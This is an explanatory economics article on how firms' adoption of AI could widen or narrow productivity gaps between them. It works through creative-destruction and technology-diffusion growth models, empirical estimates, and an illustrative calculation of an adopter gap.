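# How AI adoption by firms can widen productivity gaps in models of growth through creative destruction

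## Productivity gaps between firms and growth by creative destruction

Creative destruction is economic growth in which a new product or method displaces the firm that supplied the old one. Joseph Schumpeter described the process in 1942. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the mathematical model that most research on it still starts from, and they shared in the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for that work. Their model explains how advanced economies have grown at a fairly steady rate since the Second World War while the firms inside them have kept appearing, taking each other's customers and closing.

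AI can change the productivity gaps between firms because they adopt it at different times and with different success. Two firms in the same industry may be alike in size, products and efficiency until one starts to use AI to write its software, answer its customers or schedule its machines. Five or ten years later, the adopter may be far ahead, the other firm may have copied it and partly or fully caught up, or the adopter may have spent heavily on a system that never worked and fallen behind. How common each outcome is, and their combined effect when thousands of firms face the same choice, depends on how firms in general become more or less productive relative to their rivals.

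### Measuring the distance between two firms

Productivity is output relative to inputs. Labour productivity divides output by the number of workers or of hours. It is easy to compute, but it flatters firms with a lot of equipment: two equally skilled bakeries will differ in loaves per worker if one has bigger ovens. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by dividing output by all measured inputs together. With output Y, capital K, labour L and materials M, a common form is

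TFP = Y / (Kᵃ · Lᵇ · Mᶜ)

where each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. TFP is a leftover, so anything that raises output without appearing among the measured inputs ends up in it. A firm that spends two years putting its data in order for an AI system has made an investment. If its accounts do not record that investment as capital, the later payoff will look like TFP. Prices get in too, because most datasets record revenue and not physical quantities. A firm that can charge more will look more productive even if it makes nothing more efficiently.

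Economists usually compare firms' productivity in logarithms. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural log, so a firm 20 log points ahead of another is about 22 percent more productive. The adopter gap is the difference in average log productivity between firms that use AI and firms that do not. Productivity dispersion is how widely productivity varies across all firms in an industry or economy, usually measured as the ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to productivity at the 10th.

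Productivity gaps between firms were large long before AI. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, uses data going back to 1977 and gives an average 90/10 gap in TFP of 65 log points within narrow US manufacturing industries, such as the making of saw blades. This means the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Some industries had much wider gaps, and Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India. A gap of 10 log points between AI adopters and non-adopters would help adopters considerably, but it would be less than a sixth of the average 90/10 gap within US manufacturing industries.

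These differences also last. When researchers regress a producer's TFP on its own TFP a year earlier, they get a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so a plant 20 log points above its industry's average this year will, on average, be 12 to 16 points above it next year. If the same rate of decay held for five years, only 2 to 7 points would remain. We should therefore expect a gap to narrow somewhat even without AI, and a lead that keeps growing needs an explanation. More productive producers are also more likely to survive, a result that Syverson describes as nearly invariant to country, period and industry.

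### The quality ladder

Aghion and Howitt's model offers a theory of how firms gain and lose their leads. For example, one firm might own the best version of a single product, such as accounting software. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the prize, gives a compact account of what happens next in the model.

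The owner charges a monopoly price and earns more profit the better its product is. Outsiders do research to improve on that product. Whether they succeed is random, but spending more raises the odds, and the cost of improving a product rises in proportion to its quality. An outsider that succeeds multiplies the product's quality by a step λ, greater than 1, and patents the new version. Customers switch to it, so the old owner's patent becomes worthless and that firm exits. The next innovator starts from the improved version and raises quality by another step, which is why economists call this a quality ladder.

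Now suppose the economy contains a great many such products, and that innovations arrive on each of them at an average rate of μ per year. On any one product progress comes in unpredictable jumps. Across all of them the luck averages out. Each innovation adds ln λ to the log of a product's quality, and a fraction μ of products gets one each year, so the growth rate is

g = μ ln λ

The formula is exact when total output is a geometric average over the products. The Academy's version uses an arithmetic average and gives μ(λ − 1), which is slightly higher.

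If each innovation improves a product by 10 percent (λ = 1.1) and each product is improved once every five years on average (μ = 0.2), growth is μ ln λ = 0.2 × 0.095, or 1.9 percent a year. A firm that takes over a product holds it for 1/μ = 5 years on average.

What is it worth to hold the product? Call the value v, the annual profit π and the interest rate r (less any growth in the profit itself). An investor who owns the firm needs a return of rv each year. The firm pays π, and with probability μ it loses everything. So rv = π − μv, which rearranges to

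v = π / (r + μ)

At an interest rate r of 4 percent, a monopoly earning $1 million a year is worth $25 million if no rival can ever displace it, but only about $4.2 million if the yearly rate of displacement μ is 0.2.

Doubling μ to 0.4 doubles growth to 3.8 percent, but it cuts the time a winning firm can expect to keep its profits to two and a half years and the value of winning to $2.3 million. The central tension in the model is that the innovations that make the economy grow also end the current owners' profits, and every firm doing research knows that if it succeeds, a later firm will displace it too.

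Free entry into research determines μ in the model. An outsider who succeeds wins a version 10 percent better than the current one, worth about $4.6 million in the example. If the research behind an average success costs less than that, more outsiders enter, μ rises, and the prize shrinks until it equals the cost. Suppose a new tool, perhaps AI, halves the cost of a success to $2.3 million. With r unchanged, μ rises from 0.2 to 0.44 and growth from 1.9 to 4.2 percent. In the Academy's version, the interest rate rises with growth, which offsets part of this increase. The firms doing the research are no richer, because entry lowers the prize by as much as the cost fell. Current owners lose money because they now keep their position for little more than two years on average.

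In the model, the owner of a product does no research on it because it would gain much less than an outsider from the same improvement. If the owner made the 10 percent improvement itself, the value of its position would rise from $4.2 million to $4.6 million, a gain of $0.4 million. An outsider making the same improvement would gain the whole $4.6 million. Economists call this the Arrow replacement effect, after Kenneth Arrow, because the incumbent would mostly be replacing its own profits. The incumbent does have a motive to defend its position by lobbying for rules that make entry or research harder, since these protect it and its patent does not.

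The turnover in the model also occurs among real firms. In a typical year more than 10 percent of US firms enter or exit, and most of this turnover happens within narrow industries. Industries with higher exit rates tend to have faster growth in labour productivity, but this is a correlation, and a third factor could drive both.

### Firms as collections of products

Most firms now deciding about AI are unlike a one-product firm that closes the first time a rival beats it. *Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation* (Klette and Kortum, 2002) keeps the quality ladder but models a firm as a collection of product lines. A firm gains a line when its research improves on another firm's product, loses a line when another firm improves on one of its products, and exits when it has no lines left.

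Peters and Zilibotti (2021), in *Creative Destruction, Distance to Frontier, and Economic Development*, give a simple version in which every product line has the same sales and number of workers, so a firm's size is its number of lines, n. Research also scales with size, so a firm with twice as many lines wins new ones twice as often.

In the example, suppose innovations arrive on each product line at a rate of 0.2 a year, 0.15 from existing firms and 0.05 from newcomers. On average, a ten-line firm gains 1.5 lines a year and loses 2, while a one-line firm gains 0.15 and loses 0.2. Both shrink by 5 percent a year on average, and new firms take over the difference. Individual firms' results vary widely around that average, and this luck alone produces a few large firms, many small ones and a steady flow of exits. Size protects a firm by spreading the risk. A line has a 63 percent chance of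 falling to a rival within five years, but a firm with four lines that wins no new ones has about a 16 percent chance of losing all four.

This let Klette and Kortum explain why firms that spend a larger fraction of revenue on research tend to be more productive, yet are not noticeably larger and do not grow faster. The steady one-at-a-time gains fit the evidence less well. In *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts*, Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues (2025) found from product-level records for nearly all French manufacturers that firms often add several products in quick succession, and that these bursts account for most of the variation in growth between firms. If AI adoption sets off such bursts, a few adopters could quickly pull ahead while the average adopter gains little.

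### How much growth comes from displacement

In the ladder model, all growth comes from firms taking each other's markets. But firms also improve products they already own, and some introduce products that replace nothing. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, tried to measure how much each source contributes to growth, using employment records for US private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013.

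They could not observe products in those records, so they inferred each kind of innovation from the changes in employment it should cause. When a firm captures a rival's product, its employment rises sharply and the rival's falls sharply. A firm that slightly improves its own product grows a little. New firms must have gained their workers by taking over existing products or introducing new ones. They built a model that included all these channels and chose its parameters so that the simulated firms matched the real ones on job creation and destruction, the employment share of new firms, exit rates by size and several other statistics. This gave the following breakdown.

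| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |
| Share from creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Share from firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Share from brand new products | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Displacement accounts for about a quarter of growth, and existing firms' work on their own products accounts for well over half. These estimates depend mostly on the share of job creation at firms that less than tripled in size over five years. That share was 32 percent in the first decade and about 36 percent after that, far more than if firms grew only by capturing other firms' products. Exit rates also contradict pure creative destruction, under which a large firm's exit rate should be the small firms' rate raised to the power of their size ratio. Large firms in the data are about 16 times the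 size of small ones, so their exit rate should be practically zero. In fact, about 6 percent of large firms exit each year, against 8 percent of small ones.

The inference is indirect, with signs of error in both directions. In the fitted model, modest growth accounts for 21 percent of job creation in the last decade, against 36 percent in the data, which suggests that the model overstates displacement. On the other hand, employment may understate how much firms change, since hiring and firing are slow and costly. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues calculated the job flows that productivity changes alone would have caused in manufacturing plants, the share of job creation from modest growth fell from 50 to 32 percent, which looks more like displacement. The one-quarter figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

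If firms use AI mostly as they have used earlier innovations, most of the gain will come from adopters improving what they already sell. An adopter can pull ahead of its rivals this way for years without driving any of them out of business, so the gaps show up as productivity dispersion rather than firm exits.

### Why weaker firms stay in business

The simplest ladder model has no observable productivity gaps between firms, because the old producer stops producing when an innovator arrives. If the step is large, the newcomer can charge the full monopoly price and still no one will buy the old version. If the step is small, the newcomer sets its price just low enough to keep the old firm out. In both cases the less productive firm sells nothing, so it does not appear in the statistics.

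Comparing surviving firms does not reveal a gap either. In Peters and Zilibotti's version of the model, a firm with n product lines has n times the sales and n times the production workers of a firm with one line, so revenue per production worker is the same in every firm. Some firms make their products far more efficiently than others, but they pass the whole difference on to customers through lower prices. The measured productivity gap between adopters and non-adopters is therefore zero by construction.

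Within real industries, the 90/10 productivity ratio is near 2, so a model that compares adopters with non-adopters has to keep less productive firms in the market. One way is to assume that firms sell differentiated products. In a model that Syverson sketches, potential entrants pay a sunk cost to learn their productivity, and those whose productivity is too low to cover their fixed costs never open. Firms above that cutoff can differ widely in productivity and still coexist, because the most productive firm cannot profitably serve the whole market. Either its costs rise as it expands, or it would have to cut its price to win customers who prefer other products.

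If this explanation is right, weak firms should be rarer where buyers switch easily between suppliers. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, reports that across 443 US manufacturing industries, those with more interchangeable products had less productivity dispersion and higher median productivity. Ready-mixed concrete gives a cleaner test because it is nearly uniform and too heavy to truck far. Local markets with more building work, and so more concrete plants close together, had narrower productivity gaps and fewer very weak plants. Even for near-commodities such as sugar and cardboard boxes, a shift in demand for a producer's goods had four times as much effect on its chance of survival as an equal shift in its physical productivity. A firm that does not adopt AI may therefore last a long time if it has loyal customers.

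Slow displacement also keeps weak firms in business. Peters and Zilibotti include firms that never innovate after they enter and sell their one original product until another firm replaces them. These firms make up a large part of the economy where creative destruction is slow, as Peters and Zilibotti estimate it to be in India.

Step-by-step competition is a third device. A firm that has fallen behind must draw level with the leader before it can overtake, whereas in the basic ladder an outsider can leap straight past. Each product therefore has a leader and a follower, and the number of steps between them can grow or shrink. Other models let a firm copy a better method that already exists elsewhere. Copying takes money or time, so some firms put it off and gaps do not close at once. The spread of productivity then depends on how fast the leaders move ahead compared with how fast the rest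 copy them.

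## How innovation and copying set the spread of productivity

In any model of the spread of productivity, leading firms must keep pulling ahead through innovation while lagging firms keep catching up by copying. If firms only innovate, and some are luckier than others, the gap between the best and worst grows forever. With copying alone, all firms eventually match the best one, and growth stops because there is nothing left to copy.

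### Innovators, adopters and everyone else

Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2017), in *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation*, combine innovation and copying in one model. All firms make the same good, and a firm's productivity, output and profit are the same number. The productivity gap between two firms depends only on how each one improves, because firms do not take customers from each other as they do on the quality ladder.

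At any moment a firm is either creative or stagnant, and it switches between the two states at random. A creative firm's productivity grows at a rate γ, and a stagnant firm's does not grow. In the paper's numerical example, γ is 2 percent a year, a creative spell lasts about eleven months on average and a stagnant one almost two years, so roughly a third of firms are creative at any time.

A firm can also pay to adopt. It then picks another firm at random and switches at once to that firm's technology, which may be barely better than its own or the best in the economy. The cost is the same for everyone, but a weak firm gives up less when it abandons its old technology. Adoption therefore follows a threshold rule: every firm at or below some level of productivity adopts, and every firm above it carries on as it is. Because adopters jump immediately, no firm stays below the threshold, and the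 threshold is also the productivity of the worst firm in business. At that point

value of carrying on = expected value of a random draw − cost of adopting

In the numerical example, adopting costs about 25 times the worst firm's annual profit. If it cost more, firms would wait longer and fall further behind before adopting.

In the long run the threshold rises 2 percent a year, as fast as the productivity of the most creative firms. A creative firm therefore only keeps pace with the threshold, while a stagnant firm loses about 2 log points a year relative to it. A firm that starts 20 log points above the threshold and is creative a third of the time will take about 15 years on average to fall to it, and will then adopt.

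### When the range stays finite

The model has one more ingredient. Each year every firm has a small chance η, about one in a thousand in the example, of jumping straight to the frontier. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti prove that if η is above zero, and the economy starts with a finite range of productivity, there is exactly one steady state (given some restrictions on the other parameters). In it the economy grows at γ and the distance from worst firm to best is finite. In logs that distance is

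z̄ = ln(γf / η) / α

where f is the density of stagnant firms at the very bottom and α measures how quickly firms thin out as productivity rises. With the example's numbers z̄ is about 1.6, so the best firm is around five times as productive as the worst. The 90/10 gap works out at roughly 90 log points, against Syverson's average of 65 for US manufacturing. That is fairly close for a model whose parameters the authors chose to match other things, such as firm growth and the interest rate.

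If η is zero, the range is finite at any date but grows without limit. With very many firms, a few will always have been creative continuously since the start. These firms keep pulling ahead, and they are such a tiny share of all firms that almost no adopter ever draws one to copy. When η is positive, other firms keep jumping to the frontier, so a leader that turns stagnant is soon overtaken.

Faster innovation widens the range of productivity and puts more firms far above the bottom. Cheaper adoption narrows the range and leaves fewer firms far above the bottom. More frequent copying jumps also narrow the range, but they put more firms well above the bottom. A technology such as AI could therefore widen or narrow the spread, depending on whether it does more for firms trying to get ahead or for those trying to catch up. In this version of the model, long-run growth stays at γ whether copying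 becomes cheaper or more frequent. Cheaper adoption brings the average firm closer to the frontier, which is a level effect.

### A distribution that moves forward without changing shape

In the steady state, productivity at every point of the distribution doubles about every 35 years, and the most productive firm stays about five times as productive as the least productive. Mathematicians call this pattern a travelling wave. *Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) simplifies it to a ladder of productivity levels with a fixed number of rungs.

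In each period, a fraction *a* of the firms on every rung innovate and climb one rung. The others stay where they are, except those on the bottom rung, which all jump to a higher rung. Some copy a firm above them, and some leapfrog to a new rung just above the old top. The bottom rung is now empty and there is a new one at the top, so the ladder stays the same length and the process repeats one rung higher.

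In the steady state, the share of firms on a rung is proportional to the probability that a jump lands on that rung or above it. For example, if there are three rungs, and half of all jumps land on the lowest rung of the new ladder, 30 percent on the middle and 20 percent on the top, the shares are in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.2. From lowest to highest, that is 59, 29 and 12 percent of firms. One period later, the same percentages apply one rung higher.

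The innovation rate *a* does not appear in this result because it affects how quickly the economy settles into the steady state but not the steady state itself. In the earlier model, faster innovation widens the range, but here the length of the ladder is fixed in advance. If firms instead decide when to pay for a jump, the length of the ladder is the distance a firm will let itself fall before it pays. A firm that can leapfrog to the top pays when the value of being there, minus the cost, exceeds the value of slipping down one more rung. The distance therefore depends on the cost, the innovation rate, the size of the steps and how much firms discount the future.

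It is more realistic to assume that a method is easier to copy when more firms already use it. With ten rungs, 24 percent of firms sit on the bottom rung if a tenth of all jumps reach the new top, and 14 percent do if half of them reach it. If none do, there is no steady state with firms spread along the ladder. Only the fraction *a* of top firms that innovate again stays on the top rung, and no firm replaces those that drop out, because a rung that nobody occupies yet cannot be copied. If *a* is one half, about a thousandth of the original share is left after ten periods. The first model has the same problem when η is zero.

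Both results assume an unlimited number of firms, so that luck averages out. When Benhabib, Brunet and Hager assume a finite number, the productivity gap between the best and worst firms fluctuates at random and occasionally becomes large. A gap that opens in one industry over a few years may therefore arise by chance, without any change in how easily firms innovate or copy.

### Why a laggard would pay to catch up

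On the quality ladder a firm with the second-best version sells nothing, so there is no point in paying to get halfway to the leader. In the first model there is a point only because firms do not compete at all. Ma and Lee (2026), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption in a Search Economy*, bring competition back and keep laggards in business by assuming that buyers do not know every seller. Each buyer comes across a random handful of firms that sell the same product and buys from the cheapest. When a firm meets a buyer, its chance of making the sale is

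e^(−nF)

where n is the average number of sellers a buyer meets and F is the share of sellers with lower prices. If n is 3, the firm with the middle price wins 22 percent of the buyers it meets and the most expensive firm wins 5 percent. Every firm makes some profit. More productive firms make more, since they win more buyers and also charge a larger markup over cost. A modest improvement therefore pays. As in the first model, only the least productive firms actually pay the cost and draw a new technology.

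Firms that adopt erode the advantage of those that don't. Firms in the middle of the productivity distribution lose the most, because those at the top are too far ahead for adopters to threaten their profits much, and those near the bottom will soon adopt themselves.

In the basic version of the model, how hard it is for buyers to find sellers does not affect how much laggards adopt. Worse search raises markups, which makes adoption more attractive, but it also leaves more workers in inefficient firms, which lowers demand, and the two effects cancel exactly. This result fails once firms can enter freely, choose how hard to look for buyers, or innovate beyond the frontier.

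Ma and Lee also fit the model to US data for the past three decades. Over that period the upper tail of the productivity distribution thickened, which in the model should have raised growth by giving laggards a stronger reason to adopt, but growth slowed. The model can fit both facts only if the cost of adoption rose by between 45 and 121 percent, depending on the version. Because this increase is calculated as a residual, it includes the effect of any cause of the slowdown that the model leaves out. It is therefore better evidence that something has held laggards back than of how strong that obstacle is.

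### Whether easier copying raises growth

Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti then drop the assumption that the frontier moves at a given speed and let creative firms choose how much to spend on innovation. A firm just above the threshold spends nothing, because it will soon replace its technology anyway. Spending rises with productivity, and the firms at the frontier set the economy's growth rate.

Even leading firms expect to fall behind one day, and they can adopt when they do. The cheaper adoption is, the less they lose by falling behind, so they spend less on staying ahead. A subsidy to adoption would therefore narrow the productivity gaps between firms and lower long-run growth. A narrow range of productivity also sustains itself, because leaders near the adoption threshold innovate little and so never get far from it. The same economy can settle into either a narrow or a wide range, and it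 grows more slowly in the narrow one. The calculated differences in growth are small, with rates close to 2 percent in every case.

The conclusion can reverse if adopters have to pay a licence fee to the firm whose technology they take. Leaders then earn money from laggards, and cheaper adoption brings them more licensees. In the numerical case where adopter and owner split the gains equally, subsidising adoption raises growth. Up to a point, stronger protection for owners also raises growth, while making the distribution of productivity more unequal. But if owners can demand nearly all of the gain, few laggards adopt and leaders earn little from fees.

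### When copying gets harder

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates make the best-known argument that copying has become harder. They set out to explain why fewer US firms have been entering, growing quickly and displacing others since the 1980s. In a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, they argue that most of the change is explained by a decline in knowledge diffusion, the process through which laggards learn from frontier firms and put their practices to use.

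Akcigit and Ates (2021), in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, separate two effects. The composition effect is the change in the share of markets that have a dominant leader. In a simplified example, one of two level rivals pulls ahead at a rate of 0.3 a year, and laggards catch up at a rate of 0.2. In the long run, 60 percent of markets have a leader. If the catch-up rate falls to 0.1, the share rises to 75 percent, though no firm has become better at innovating. The incentive effect is the change in how firms behave at a given gap. A leader whose rival cannot learn from it feels less pressure and has less reason to experiment. As a result, gaps widen and growth slows.

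*Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, reports that falling diffusion can account for most of the trends associated with weaker dynamism. The paper infers this from how well a model fits several trends at once. Nobody has observed the rate of diffusion, and another cause that produced the same trends would fit equally well.

*Heterogeneous innovations and growth under imperfect technology spillovers* (Jo and Kim, 2026) examines more closely what leaders do when rivals learn slowly. Firms in the model can improve their own products or try to take over another firm's. To take over a product, a firm must first learn the current owner's technology, and with some probability it learns only the previous period's version.

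That delay can let an owner keep its market. An owner's improvement raises quality by an estimated 12.3 percent, and a successful challenger's by 23.9 percent. Suppose a product had quality 100 last period and its owner has since raised it to 112.3. A challenger who knows the current version reaches 139. One who knows only the old version reaches 123.9, so the owner keeps the market if it improves the product again in the meantime, to 126.1. An owner that made no improvement last period does not have this defense, because the challenger already knows the latest version.

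Firms with a recent lead put the most effort into improving their own products. In the calibrated model, which covers US manufacturing in six-year periods, a product's owner has an 80 percent chance of improving it if the owner also did so in the previous period, and an 8 percent chance if nobody did. An owner that has just captured the product from a rival has a 54 percent chance, because its lead is larger and it is less likely to be overtaken. Leaders in the model work hardest while a rival could still overtake them and ease off once their lead is large enough to protect them. This partly reconciles the model with Akcigit and Ates's claim that leaders relax when rivals fall behind.

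When Jo and Kim raise the probability of learning the current technology by about 60 percent, firms improve their own products less and attempt more takeovers. Growth from domestic firms rises from 1.9 to 2.3 percent a year, because takeovers add more to growth than these defensive improvements do. This is the opposite of the free-riding result, where easier copying slows growth. The results differ because copying in Jo and Kim's model is the first step towards taking the leader's market, while in the other model it is only a way to recover from falling behind.

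The size of the gain depends on how much growth comes from displacement. In Jo and Kim's baseline, displacement accounts for about 60 percent of growth, counting startups. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate about a quarter. If their estimate is closer to the truth, faster learning would probably add less than 0.4 points.

Patent records support the mechanism itself. Jo and Kim used the share of a patent's citations that go to the firm's own earlier patents as a sign that the firm was improving its own products. Among about 740,000 US patents from 1982 to 1999, those that cited only the firm's own work built on knowledge 1.6 to 1.8 years newer than those that cited only other firms' work. The gap could reflect the time needed to learn a technology or to improve on it, and these data cannot distinguish the two. A change in the law gives a better test. From late 2000, the US patent office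 had to publish new applications 18 months after filing, rather than only when it granted the patent. Firms in the fields where delays had been longest then cited themselves less, relative to firms in other fields, as the model predicts when learning gets easier.

One of Jo and Kim's results casts doubt on the claim that slower diffusion caused the slowdown. Between 1992 and 2007, growth in US manufacturing fell from 1.9 to 0.9 percent a year, and the average learning time in the patent data rose from 2.3 to 2.6 years. Yet when they refitted the model to 2007, the estimated probability of learning a rival's current technology was about 20 percent higher than in 1992. Resetting it to its 1992 value hardly changed growth. In their account, other changes in innovation slowed growth and, as a by-product, lengthened learning times.

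### What a laggard needs in order to copy

Real laggards face more obstacles to copying than these models include. In all of the models, a laggard that decides to copy can do so, though it may have to wait or pay. In the first model, it finds another firm, pays, and immediately reaches that firm's full productivity.

To copy a leader, other firms first have to be able to see what it does. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why innovation isn't translating into productivity growth*, Akcigit says that firms in the mid-twentieth century could visit each other's factories and take rival products apart. Much production now runs on private data and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. Some of a leader's measured advantage also comes from the higher prices that loyal customers will pay, and copying the leader's processes would not give a competitor those customers.

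Cost is a second obstacle, and the models give it little weight. In the numerical example, spending 25 years' profit is worthwhile for the worst firm because the benefit lasts indefinitely and the firm can always find the money. A real bank might well refuse to lend that much to an industry's least productive firm. The firms with most to gain from copying would then be the least able to pay for it, and adopters would come from the middle of the distribution, where firms have cash. Firms at the bottom would keep falling further behind until they closed. Even firms with enough money may be limited in what they can copy. In a related model by Michael König, Jan Lorenz and Fabrizio Zilibotti, copying is free but firms have a limited capacity to absorb what they find.

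Finally, the copying has to be legal. Ma and Lee point to evidence that large incumbents hold back smaller rivals through strategic patenting, lawsuits and limits on where their own employees can work next. Those limits matter because people take know-how with them when they change jobs. A large firm can also buy a promising patent and leave the technology unused, according to a summary of Akcigit and Ates's work by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. Licensing makes copying legal, but it is still expensive for the laggard. If the owner takes half of the gain, the laggard needs twice the benefit to justify the same spending on adoption.

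Firms may also have to choose between secrecy and patent protection. A patent must describe the invention, so rivals can learn about a method even if they are not allowed to use it. A firm that keeps an algorithm secret usually has no claim against a rival that works it out independently. Akcigit leaves open whether firms are learning less from leaders or are afraid to use what they learn. Jo and Kim's measure of learning cannot settle the question because it is based on patent citations. Patents could be getting easier to learn from while unpatented data and software become harder to copy, and citations would show only the first change.

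## How adopting AI changes a firm's productivity level and growth

AI can raise a firm's productivity in two ways. It may lower the cost of the work the firm already does, which raises productivity once. Economists call this a level effect. Or it may help the firm find better products and methods, which produces a lasting increase in its productivity growth rate, called a growth effect. Rivals that keep copying the firm will eventually erase a lead that comes from a level effect, but with a growth effect the firm keeps renewing its lead while they copy.

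### Cheaper tasks and faster research

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, cite a study in which generative AI made call-centre staff 14 percent more productive. Suppose a firm that spends 10 percent of its costs on a call centre gets the same gain. It can answer the same calls with about 12 percent fewer staff hours, which cuts its total costs by 1.2 percent, less whatever it pays for the AI. The next year it answers calls at the same speed with the same tool, so it gains nothing further. To raise the firm's productivity level by 10 log points, AI would have to cut its total costs by nearly a tenth.

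Some of the benefit may never appear in TFP. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, write a firm's output as

Y = A(I) · F(K, L, I)

where I is the amount of AI the firm uses and A is its TFP. If AI enters only through F, it is an input like electricity. Suppose the firm buys AI up to the point where the last dollar spent on it adds a dollar of output, and its accounts record the spending. A little more AI then raises output per worker but leaves TFP about where it was. Adopters could therefore be well ahead in labour productivity and barely ahead in TFP. If AI enters through A, it produces ideas that make all of the firm's inputs more productive, and TFP rises.

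AI raises a firm's growth rate only if it provides a steady supply of new ideas. The quality ladder's growth formula, μ ln λ, where μ is the frequency of improvements and λ is the factor by which each one raises quality, also applies to a single firm improving its own products. If AI lets a firm make three 10 percent improvements every ten years instead of two, its growth rises from 1.9 to 2.9 percent a year. Making each improvement 15 percent instead of 10, at the old frequency, has almost the same effect. A growth advantage of 1 percentage point gives a firm the same lead after ten years as a one-time gain of 10 log points, and twice that lead after twenty.

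Level and growth effects are hard to tell apart in a few years of data. A firm that installs AI one department at a time might spread a 10-point level gain over five years. It would grow 2 points a year faster than its rivals during that time, and the advantage would not be clearly temporary until the sixth year. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) found in *AI and Productivity* that adopters later patent more than non-adopters. A growth effect would require this, but patent counts do not measure productivity.

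### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues ask which of three older inventions generative AI most resembles. One of them, the light bulb, let people see better at work and reduced accidents. Productivity grew faster while the bulb was spreading. Once nearly every workplace had one, growth returned to its old rate, but the level of productivity stayed permanently higher.

The electric dynamo had longer-lasting effects. Factories had used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Replacing the belts with wires and electric motors saved energy at once, and it also let owners rearrange the factory floor, which brought further savings. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology because many industries use it, it leads to other innovations, and it keeps improving. Each gain is a level effect, but growth can stay high for decades because new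 gains start before earlier ones have finished.

The compound microscope made research itself more efficient. An invention like this can raise growth for as long as it keeps making discoveries easier, so of the three, the microscope comes closest to a pure growth effect.

These differences affect the adopter gap because late adopters can catch up on some gains much more easily than on others. If AI is like the light bulb, the early adopters' lead ends when everyone else has installed it. If AI is like the dynamo, the lead depends on where the improvements occur. A firm that first subscribes to an AI service in 2030 gets the 2030 version, so seven years of improvement in the service add little to the lead of a firm that subscribed in 2023. But each firm has to reorganise its own work around the service, so an early start on that can add more to the lead. If AI is like the microscope, the adopter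 accumulates its own discoveries, which a latecomer cannot get by subscribing.

There is strong evidence that AI keeps getting better and cheaper. In 2007, a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, cost $349 and could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024, one that cost $299 could do 15.1 trillion. The price per unit of computing fell about 24 percent a year over those 17 years, according to *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their paper. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

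Baily and colleagues have thinner evidence that generative AI resembles the microscope, a tool for making discoveries. Scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than of employment. In each quarter since 2023, about 60 US public companies have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. Both facts show that researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover with it. Baily and colleagues also point to a 50 percent rise in patents related to AI. That rise was complete by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the patents are for inventions in AI, whereas the microscope comparison depends on inventions made with it.

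"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI could both spur further innovation across the economy, as the dynamo did, and make research more productive, as the microscope did. It expects a noticeable rise in labour productivity growth, but with a wide range of plausible outcomes. The basic inventions behind modern computing existed by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later. The boost from older technologies, including earlier forms of machine learning, may also be fading. In that case generative AI would have to contribute as much as they did just to keep productivity growing at its recent pace.

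### How wide the gap becomes

A small calculation shows how growth effects and copying together set the adopter gap. It is an illustration, not a published result. Divide an industry into adopters and non-adopters, and let d be the adopter gap in log points. Each year the adopters' own improvements outpace the others' by Δg points, and the others close a fraction δ of the gap by copying. The gap therefore changes each year by

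Δg − δd

When the gap is small, copying closes only a little of it and the gap widens. As it grows, the same fraction amounts to more points, until copying takes away as much each year as the adopters add. The gap then stays at

d = Δg / δ

If AI adopters have a growth advantage of 1 percentage point a year and other firms close 5 percent of the productivity gap each year, the gap settles at 20 log points. If the other firms close 2.5 percent, it settles at 40. If they cannot copy the adopters at all, it widens without limit.

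In a pure level effect, Δg is zero and the gap starts at its full size. A 10-point gap then shrinks by 5 percent a year, to about 3.7 points after 20 years. The table compares these cases over time.

| Years since adoption | 1-point growth advantage, δ = 5% | 1-point growth advantage, δ = 2.5% | 1-point growth advantage, δ = 0 | One-time 10-point gain, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
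| 10 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Long run | 20 | 40 | no limit | 0 |

After ten years the three growth cases are only about 2 points apart, although their long-run outcomes are very different. Firms have used generative AI for about four years, so even with perfect data on the adopter gap so far, we could not tell whether it will level off at 20 points or keep widening.

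Once the gap settles, adopters still improve faster through their own efforts, but non-adopters gain exactly enough from copying to grow at the same rate. That rate is one point higher than before AI. As long as δ is above zero, non-adopters therefore eventually share in the faster growth, though with δ at 5 percent they remain 20 points behind. Comparing the two groups' growth rates understates AI's effect more and more over time. At the same δ, adopters grow 1 point faster than non-adopters in the first year but only about 0.4 points faster after 20 years, even though AI's effect on their own improvement has not changed.

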